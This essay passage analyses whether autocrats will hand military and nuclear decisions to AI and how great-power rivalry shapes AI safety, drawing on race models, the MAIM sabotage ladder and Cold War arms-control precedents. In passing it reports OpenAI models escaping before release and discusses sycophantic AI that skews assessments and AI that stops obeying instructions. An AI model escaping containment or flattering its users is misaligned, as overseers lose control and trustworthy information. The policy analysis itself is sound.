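China stored most of its warheads for decades at a central site in the Qinling mountains, away from the missile brigades. Its leaders had reason to distrust their commanders. In October 1969 the defence minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces, including the missile units, on high alert. By several accounts, he did so before Mao had approved it. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged coup plot. But distrust is only one explanation for the central storage. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so it did not need to retaliate quickly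 as long as enough missiles survived an attack.

China has loosened this arrangement as American weapons have become more accurate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. The year before, Xi had replaced both the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. If China's leaders had considered only their distrust of officers, they would have kept all the warheads in storage in the mountains.

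Saddam Hussein had survived several plots and executed many officers, yet Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors in 1995 that he had delegated authority to use chemical and biological weapons during the Gulf War of 1991. Commanders reportedly had advance orders to fire missiles carrying these weapons if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. The officials may have exaggerated, and since no such attack came, nobody knows whether the commanders would have obeyed. Saddam also limited the risk of delegating. The orders covered only one extreme event, and by some accounts a security agency run by his relatives held the weapons.

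North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces sets out a similar arrangement. It gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" could refer to standing orders to officers rather than to a machine.

In all these cases, rulers kept tight control until they feared that an enemy would cut them off from their forces, and then gave up as little control as they could. That is reassuring about peacetime, but much less so about a crisis. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis can lead to nuclear war even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

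### When the army writes the rules

India and Pakistan are the most difficult cases for Feaver's theory. Arceneaux tested it on them because both declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, after Feaver had published the theory.

India divides control of its nuclear weapons, although Feaver's theory predicts that its leaders will delegate control because the army has never attempted a coup. Civilian agencies hold parts of the weapons separately, the armed forces hold the missiles and aircraft, and arming a warhead requires two codes. Pakistan has reportedly given field commanders advance authority to launch during crises, and its officers appear able to assemble and fire the weapons without authorization. The theory predicts tight control there, since Pakistan's generals have repeatedly seized power.

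Arceneaux argues that an army strong enough to intervene in politics can also choose its command system, and that armies prefer weapons they can use quickly. Feaver's prediction about distrust therefore depends on a ruler strong enough to impose his choice. In a country that the army runs, such as Myanmar, officers would likewise decide how much freedom to give military AI. A weak civilian ruler might greatly fear an automated army but be unable to prevent one.

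### The Party commands the gun

Xi is in a much stronger position. Mao declared in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still belongs to the Party rather than the state. Political commissars share authority with commanders, Party committees make major decisions in military units, and Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, the commission's most senior general, under investigation. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, accused him of undermining Xi's authority as chairman.

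This system works by watching people. A commissar can learn which colonel is bitter about a missed promotion, but he has no comparable way to judge a neural network. Requiring commanders to make the decisions would therefore keep military power with people the Party knows how to supervise. *PLA Daily* has promised for years that AI can't replace commanders, although *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) suggests that the newspaper may no longer be able to keep this promise. The promise also protects commanders' jobs, so it doesn't prove that the Party fears AI.

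### AI that officers can't predict or trust

Writers in China's defence establishment have discussed unreliable AI for years. Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to using military AI. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

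Some authors warned that people might not be able to control AI systems completely, and that losing control could escalate a conflict. Others thought that algorithms whose reasoning nobody can explain would be dangerous in nuclear command or early warning.

Many of their other worries were more ordinary. China hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and exercises are a poor substitute. Some naval data exists only on paper. An enemy could corrupt the data or trick a system into misidentifying a target. Of the examples Bresnick lists, eight concern AI that people can't explain and only two concern controllability. The list doesn't cover every complaint, but it suggests that the authors mainly wanted weapons that worked. They feared accidental wars, dead civilians and attacks on their own side, rather than an AI that might help overthrow the Party.

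Despite these worries, the authors generally favoured developing military AI, because they saw it as China's best chance to catch up with the United States. They may have understated the problems, since criticising the PLA can damage a career. They also wrote before today's AI agents existed.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* called a more recent problem, AI that adjusts the facts to suit its user's biases, a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). A ruler whose officers are afraid to give him bad news might hope to get more accurate assessments from software. If those assessments are also skewed to please him, he could start a war trusting forecasts of victory from both his generals and the software.

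Other articles in the army's newspaper are more enthusiastic. One from October 2026, which People's Daily reprinted online, opens with Friedrich Engels's observation that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. "Military Rules Come Before Algorithms", which People's Daily also reprinted that month, argues that better technology doesn't win wars until armies change their organisation, tactics and command to use it.

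### What the PLA is building

On 30 July 2026, less than two weeks after telling his audience in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control, Xi told the Politburo that he wanted more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and an "intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The two demands are compatible, because an unmanned weapon can still have a human commander. In September, however, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reports.

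*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 for AI to help with command, intelligence and targeting. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises related findings, including systems to track ships and find targets on land, at sea and in space. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets.

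Requests and parades show what an army wants, which may be well ahead of what it can use. However, CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) concludes that the PLA is making real progress, for example on drone swarms that identify and track targets and coordinate attacks. It also finds growing interest in AI that speeds up decisions, and reports that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command. Those leaders may therefore want AI partly to make up for officers they consider incompetent or disloyal.

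Chinese officers disagree about how much AI should decide. In an August 2026 issue of *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian proposed that algorithms draw up the best plans and that AI automate decisions in real time. Scholars from two military universities, including Zhu's, were more cautious in the same issue. They wanted people and machines to decide together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

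### Do autocrats automate sooner?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, thinks that distrust of soldiers could make machines attractive to autocrats. Fighter pilots can turn their weapons on the ruler. If the aircraft fly themselves or are flown remotely, a few loyalists can run a much larger force from command posts that the ruler controls. In a nuclear force, automation would leave fewer people able to refuse a launch order. Horowitz accepts that rulers who like centralised power may hesitate at first to hand decisions to machines, but he thinks they may come to embrace AI because they distrust people more. He expects the attraction to be strong for Leninist governments such as China's, because they tend not to protect themselves by setting rival armed forces against each other.

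A suspicious ruler may also distrust the people who program, supply and repair the machines. Plotters in a human army have to win over other units, but someone who steals a robot army's command codes doesn't have to persuade anyone. Automation therefore leaves the ruler with fewer possible traitors, but each of them is more dangerous. Centralised command also makes some AI less useful, because an officer gains little from a fast recommendation if he must wait for permission to follow it. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's habit of sending decisions upwards may prevent it from making full use of AI advice.

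The record so far doesn't settle the argument. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz points out that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the 1980s. Many belong to democracies, which typically use them because they can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react, not because they distrust their soldiers.

Russia is better evidence for Horowitz's argument. In 2018 Putin described an unmanned underwater weapon, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. The US Air Force, by contrast, planned to keep a crew aboard its B-21 bomber for nuclear missions. But Russia also has weaker conventional forces than the United States and relies more on nuclear weapons, which gives it a reason to take risks unrelated to disloyal soldiers. Horowitz thinks the most important factor is how confident a country is that it could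 strike back after a nuclear attack. On that view, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should be more tempted to automate than countries whose weapons would probably survive.

Rulers may also automate weapons to frighten their enemies. A nuclear threat may be more believable if the weapons will fire automatically, because the leader can't back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experimental studies with British members of parliament and the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and some read that Russia had automated its nuclear threat. All three studies gave at least some evidence that automation made threats more credible or more effective, though the results were inconsistent.

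This is a serious problem for the self-interest argument, because a ruler can benefit from appearing unable to stop his own weapons. But he only has to appear unable, so he could announce an automatic system and secretly keep an off switch, if he trusted the few people who knew about it.

### What approval means when decisions take seconds

Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but drones and other conventional weapons leave people much less time to think.

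In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, and he was right. He had several minutes to decide and a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer, since he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

An officer who supervises a swarm has neither advantage. Suppose he is responsible for 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes. He gets ten requests a minute, so he has at most six seconds for each. Ten officers could spend a minute on each request, but they would still see only the images and probabilities that the drones sent them.

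People in this position tend to trust the machine too much. Horowitz describes experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed problems it didn't report, and followed its advice even when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it. In the 2003 Iraq war, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to the downing of allied aircraft.

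Because there is so little time during the fighting, the important decisions come beforehand, when someone chooses where, for how long and what kinds of target the drones may attack. A person who can change these settings has more power than one who approves individual shots. Requiring an officer's approval also doesn't ensure the ruler's control, because a disloyal officer can approve attacks too. A ruler worried about both machines and officers would want the central leadership to unlock the weapons and more than one person to approve any change in the settings.

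He also has to choose what the drones do if nobody answers. Chinese defence writers doubt that their communications would survive an intense war, so this would happen often. If the drones hold their fire, an enemy can disarm them by jamming the signal. If they attack anyway, the approval step disappears when the fighting is worst. Feaver's dilemma applies here too, with a machine in place of the subordinate who acts alone.

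China's diplomacy leaves room for drones that attack with or without human approval. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the features of weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A ruler who fears losing control would want a rule against such weapons for his own sake. But the rule would require only a way to stop the weapon, which a drone that attacks without approval could still have, at least until the enemy jams the signal.

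## Testing whether caution survives great-power rivalry

A ruler who believes that an AI system might overthrow him may still tell his engineers to hurry, because a foreign rival could build a powerful AI first and use it against him. If he fears the rival more than the AI, he may accept a risk that he would refuse if he had no rivals.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple and much-cited model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

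The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams take fewer precautions when enmity is higher, or when the technology is one in which cutting corners helps more than skill.

An even simpler example, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see the effect on a ruler. If he and his rival are both careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is a 2% chance of a disaster that hits both. If he rushes while the rival stays careful, he wins with 80% probability, but the risk of disaster rises to 10%. Without a disaster, winning is worth 1 to him and a rival's win costs him d. A disaster costs him D, which includes his own fall if the AI stops obeying him. His expected results are:

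- If he is careful: 0.98 × (0.5 − 0.5d) − 0.02D
- If he rushes: 0.90 × (0.8 − 0.2d) − 0.10D

Rushing is better for him when D is below 2.875 + 3.875d.

| Cost of a rival's win (d) | Rushing pays if a disaster costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 14.5 |

A ruler who rates the harm from a disaster at 10 stays careful if d is 1 and rushes if d is 3, although he fears AI just as much in both cases.

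With these numbers, the ruler rushes no matter how bad a disaster would be, as long as he thinks a rival's win would be at least 26% as bad. An insecure ruler could easily think so, because he may expect to lose most of what he has whether his own AI overthrows him or a much stronger foreign power does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a rival is going to deploy a dangerous system anyway, waiting doesn't protect anyone from the disaster, so both sides ignore the disaster when they decide how fast to go.

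### When both sides rush

The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose that the risk of disaster rises to 18% if both rush, and that each again has an even chance of winning. With d = 1 and D = 5, the ruler can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| He is careful | −0.10 | −1.04 |
| He rushes | 0.04 | −0.90 |

Whatever the rival does, he does better by rushing. The same is true for the rival, so both rush and each gets −0.90 instead of the −0.10 they would get if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

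The result depends heavily on the 18% risk when both rush. At 25%, rushing against a rushing rival would give him −1.25, and he would do better to hold back. Each side would then have a reason to start early and hope the other held back.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that governments may overestimate what they would gain by racing, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. In the example, a ruler who expects his rival to copy him should stay careful, because he gets −0.10 if both are careful and −0.90 if both race.

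Mutual restraint works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and governments have at least as much to hide as companies do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that keep their newest systems hidden until release. The longer a system stays hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement on pace. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor one another well, they keep going in the hope that someone else will stop first.

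In this example, Max Tegmark's argument that Beijing has no reason to build AGI (also made in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*) holds if the risk is high enough. With a 90% risk of disaster from rushing instead of 10%, the ruler would rush only if he thought a rival's win would be about twice as bad as the disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model in which two companies race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Roussel and Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

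Whether a ruler races therefore depends largely on how likely he thinks he is to lose control of the AI. If his engineers hide bad news from him, he may rush when a better-informed ruler would not.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams whose capabilities can each be anywhere from 0 to 2, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

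| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over its rival divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40%.

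In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. If a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, public knowledge of each state's capabilities can still be the most dangerous condition. If luck matters more, public knowledge is safer than secrecy, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

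The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by saying that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

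A country can start to hurry once a close contest becomes public, as the United States did in the space race. It had given its satellite programme little priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, but had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

Today's AI race has some of the worst features of both cases. Anyone can test the models that Chinese and American companies release and see that they are months apart. But neither government can be sure what unreleased models the other country's laboratories have.

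Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races that include an autocracy. They assume that autocrats mind a disaster less than elected leaders do, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. On this assumption, races with autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy also takes fewer precautions because its rival does. The self-interest argument assumes the opposite, that an autocrat has more to fear. Both assumptions could be right about different disasters, since an accident that kills villagers may not threaten a ruler, but an AI that takes over his security forces would. If autocrats do fear loss of control more, then in the model their caution would make a democratic rival more careful too.

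### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. It then greatly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, an organisation founded in about 1973, ran nominally civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

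President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials thought this was a trick. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed in a secret American programme until he visited the American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He left for the United States the following year. The Americans may have helped create the suspicion. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the work was continuing.

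The convention had no inspections, so Soviet leaders could not check whether the Americans were cheating and had no reason to expect to be caught cheating themselves. Their suspicion was also convenient for the generals and scientists whose budgets depended on the programme, and for the leaders, who wanted the weapons. Fear of American cheating was therefore only part of the reason for the programme, and it is hard to say how large a part.

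The Soviet biological weapons programme endangered the Soviet Union itself. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the work went on. Boris Yeltsin, the local Party chief at the time, admitted as Russian president in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet biologists cited the possibility that the United States would catch up as a reason for putting progress before safety.

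The case only partly tests the self-interest argument, because anthrax can kill a ruler's subjects but can't take over his government. It shows that rulers can sign a ban on a weapon that endangers their own country, suspect the other side of breaking it, and then break it themselves on a huge scale. The Soviet Union complied much better with some of its other agreements with the United States, including several that both sides could check.

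### Is China racing?

Chinese officials had some reason to distrust American calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Dario Amodei's slowdown essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei wanted the government to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres in other countries too. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. China's foreign ministry called this fearmongering.

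From an American point of view, Amodei's two requests complement each other. Chip controls would give American companies a larger lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. But Chinese leaders gain little from a plan that tries to slow China down a lot while asking the Americans to slow down a bit. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) correctly adds that the companies calling for restraint were still acquiring computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares, though the newspaper had its own reasons for pointing this out.

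The Chinese objections continued into December. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018 and now sits on a national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

Many analysts think Beijing is more interested in useful applications, so its refusal to slow down doesn't prove that it is racing to build superintelligence. The AI Plus plan sets targets for how widely people use AI but none for reaching AGI. According to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), Xi linked open-source software to industrial development and practical applications in his July speech. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen,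 2026) reports that experts see China ahead in everyday AI apps, while its best models are close behind American ones.

If these analysts are right, Chinese leaders may expect to lose little if an American company builds a superintelligence first. In the worked example, their d would be low, so they would accept less danger. But d could rise quickly, and they would probably change their minds within a week if an American system could find China's nuclear submarines.

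Some Chinese companies want to build more than apps. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's long-term goal in September 2025, and Zhipu is raising money for a model that trains itself. The government hasn't stopped either company. They also have many competitors at home. Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Most of these are probably far from the frontier, but even a few extra competitors can matter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when there is full enmity between teams and they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

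The Chinese government is racing to spread AI and to make its own chips, and it lets companies race towards more capable models. There is no public sign of a state crash programme to build superintelligence before the United States, but one could exist in secret, as Biopreparat's work on Soviet biological weapons did for many years.

### What chip controls do to caution

By November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as second tier. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. That month the Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign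 data centres.

The export controls do seem to hold Chinese companies back. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, scored his new model, M4, 50 out of 100 and said the main problem was limited computing power. But *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) also quotes him as saying his engineers had responded by redesigning the whole system, which made it 55 times as efficient in two months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap with the leading models at up to nine months and names the controls as one cause.

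Being behind may make China more careful or less. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. China is very capable, and its rivalry with the United States is more than moderate, so this result gives little reason to expect China to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to develop AI less safely, although people in such an experiment risk far less than a ruler does.

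In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when the highest score always wins and everyone's capability is public, the state that is behind takes only a fraction, 1 − e, of the leader's precautions, where e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, that is one tenth. The trailing state's lower caution does no harm in the basic model, because only the winner uses the technology. In a second version, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and both sides invest less in safety. The second version fits AI better, since OpenAI's models escaped before the company had released them. An American lead gained through chip controls could therefore make American laboratories safer but leave a larger danger in Chinese ones.

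The controls may also raise d by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States would use a lead in AI to keep China weak. But the controls also give researchers more time. If researchers use an extra six months to learn how to control AI systems, and share the methods with China, the delay could make both countries safer.

### The same argument in Washington

American politicians cite rivalry as a reason to reject restraint at least as openly as Chinese officials do. When reporters asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he answered that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China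 and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Both articles appeared in the *Global Times*, which had an obvious interest in choosing these remarks but took them from Reuters.

Johnson's first point is reasonable if he means a long moratorium that only the United States observes, but his second doesn't follow from it. If China could be as much as nine months behind, American companies have time for some safety work. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September used up about 4% of such a lead, and most audits and safety reviews need not stop development. Bessent was more moderate, saying that laboratories should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. A better American model may well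 help with defence, but not much if the Americans lose control of it.

The American record also gives reason for doubt. Politicians who sincerely believed in the missile gap were wrong, and the government took years to find out. The United States started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German bomb. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then thousands of people were working on the bomb, and its backers had found new reasons to want it.

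Each government can now cite the other as its reason for not slowing down. If fear of rivals outweighs an authoritarian ruler's fear of AI, it can also outweigh an elected government's duty to its voters.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect officials in an AI race to tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, when scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

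Their solution relies on each country's fear of the other's AI. If a rival loses control of a superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. They describe a ladder of measures that a state could take:

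1. Spy on the project's staff, devices and messages.
2. Secretly damage its training runs, for example through hackers or insiders.
3. Openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the major powers are already in this situation, because a huge data centre is easier to sabotage than to protect. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance what they would attack, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a reckless project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site follows the rules, so no foreign official sees its secrets.

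The worked example shows why the threat of sabotage might succeed where fear of AI fails. Suppose that after sabotage there is still a 2% chance of disaster, and that the rival wins otherwise. A ruler with d = 1 and D = 5 then stays careful if he thinks the chance of sabotage is above one in eight. If d is 3, the chance has to be above 28%. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter a ruler who would otherwise rush, but the more he fears his rival, the harder he is to deter.

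The threat works only if the other side notices a reckless project in time. Satellites can detect a missile launch or a large data centre, but they can't show that a model inside the data centre has begun to improve itself. Even OpenAI took hours to stop its escaped model in September, and a foreign government would have to find out, decide and act from outside. Efficiency gains like those Yan described would also let a dangerous project fit into a smaller building.

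Sabotage may also only delay a project. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a copy, and a ruler who expects attacks will keep several copies in secret places. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will agree not to fortify their data centres, but a ruler who already distrusts his rivals has little reason to leave his most valuable project exposed.

The higher steps of the ladder also risk war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and either might treat a missile strike on a data centre as the start of a war. The threat of a strike won't deter a ruler if he doubts that his rival would take that chance over a risk it can't prove. If he believes the threat, he may race faster and more secretly to finish before the attack comes.

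Secret sabotage could also lead a ruler to misjudge why his AI system is failing. If a new system starts to ignore instructions and he knows that foreign agents are trying to corrupt it, he may blame them and tighten security when the fault lies in how his own engineers trained it. The attackers might even damage the part of the training that keeps the system obedient, and so cause the disaster they wanted to prevent.

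Inspections would reduce several of these dangers, but they are hard to combine with a plan for sabotage, because inspectors who confirm where a powerful model runs also tell their government where to strike.

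## Learning from Cold War cooperation between adversaries

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union helped each other keep nuclear weapons under control even as they prepared for war with each other. This is the best-known precedent for cooperation on AI safety between rivals, though a mixed one. American officials told Moscow about coded locks for warheads in the early 1960s but later refused similar help to China and Pakistan.

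### Coded locks for warheads

In late 1960 a group of American congressmen toured NATO bases in Europe and saw nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who accompanied them, afterwards pushed for a technical solution. Engineers developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy such devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

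Kennedy was worried about his allies and his own officers. But a Soviet colonel who fired a missile without orders could also have destroyed an American city, so Washington had a reason to want locks on Soviet warheads too. Soviet leaders, who reportedly used the KGB to help guard their warheads, had reasons of their own. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech. The United States also shared basic designs with Moscow, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

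The disclosure posed little risk to the United States. Knowing that a warhead has a combination lock doesn't help anyone open it, and adding a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. The Americans couldn't check whether Soviet engineers used the idea, but they would have been no worse off if the Soviets had ignored it. The Soviet Union did eventually fit coded locks to its weapons, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced this.

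### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and both men feared a war that neither wanted. Their governments had both proposed better communications earlier that year, but Moscow had offered them only as part of a wider disarmament programme. After the crisis, the two sides discussed communications separately from disarmament and signed an agreement the following June.

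The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) provided for a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government would write in its own language, so the two exchanged teleprinters, four sets each way, with a year's spare parts. The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of coding equipment. Each government prepared the secret key tapes for its own messages and gave the other a copy through its embassy. The coding machines were a commercial Norwegian model, and the secrecy came from the tapes, so neither government had to reveal anything about its best codes.

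Either side could check that the Washington–Moscow hotline worked by sending a test message, so neither needed inspectors. The first substantive message reached Washington on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. In it, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urged President Johnson to use his influence on Israel. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by the end of the war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. The Americans used the hotline to explain the movements of their Mediterranean fleet, which Moscow might have mistaken for preparations to join the fighting.

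Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* finds that Moscow used the hotline for much more than the two sides had intended in 1963. The paper considers the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, and argues that a fast line loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy can't keep up.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which handle routine messages such as notices of missile tests. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff test the line by making human contact every two hours. Gottemoeller negotiated a later nuclear treaty for the United States. She and Zhukov think the centres have proved their worth, but admit that it is hard to measure how much risk they have removed.

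### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

While negotiating limits on missiles, American and Soviet diplomats found that both sides were worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information about nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline. The first group's work led to the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each government promised to:

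- maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary";
- tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, and try to make the weapon harmless;
- tell the other if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to war;
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

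Radar could reveal an unannounced launch, but nobody could inspect the safeguards, and each government decided for itself whether they were good enough. A government also had to report an incident only if it judged that war might follow. Neither side had to explain how its command system worked, and Moscow could build Perimeter in secret about a decade later.

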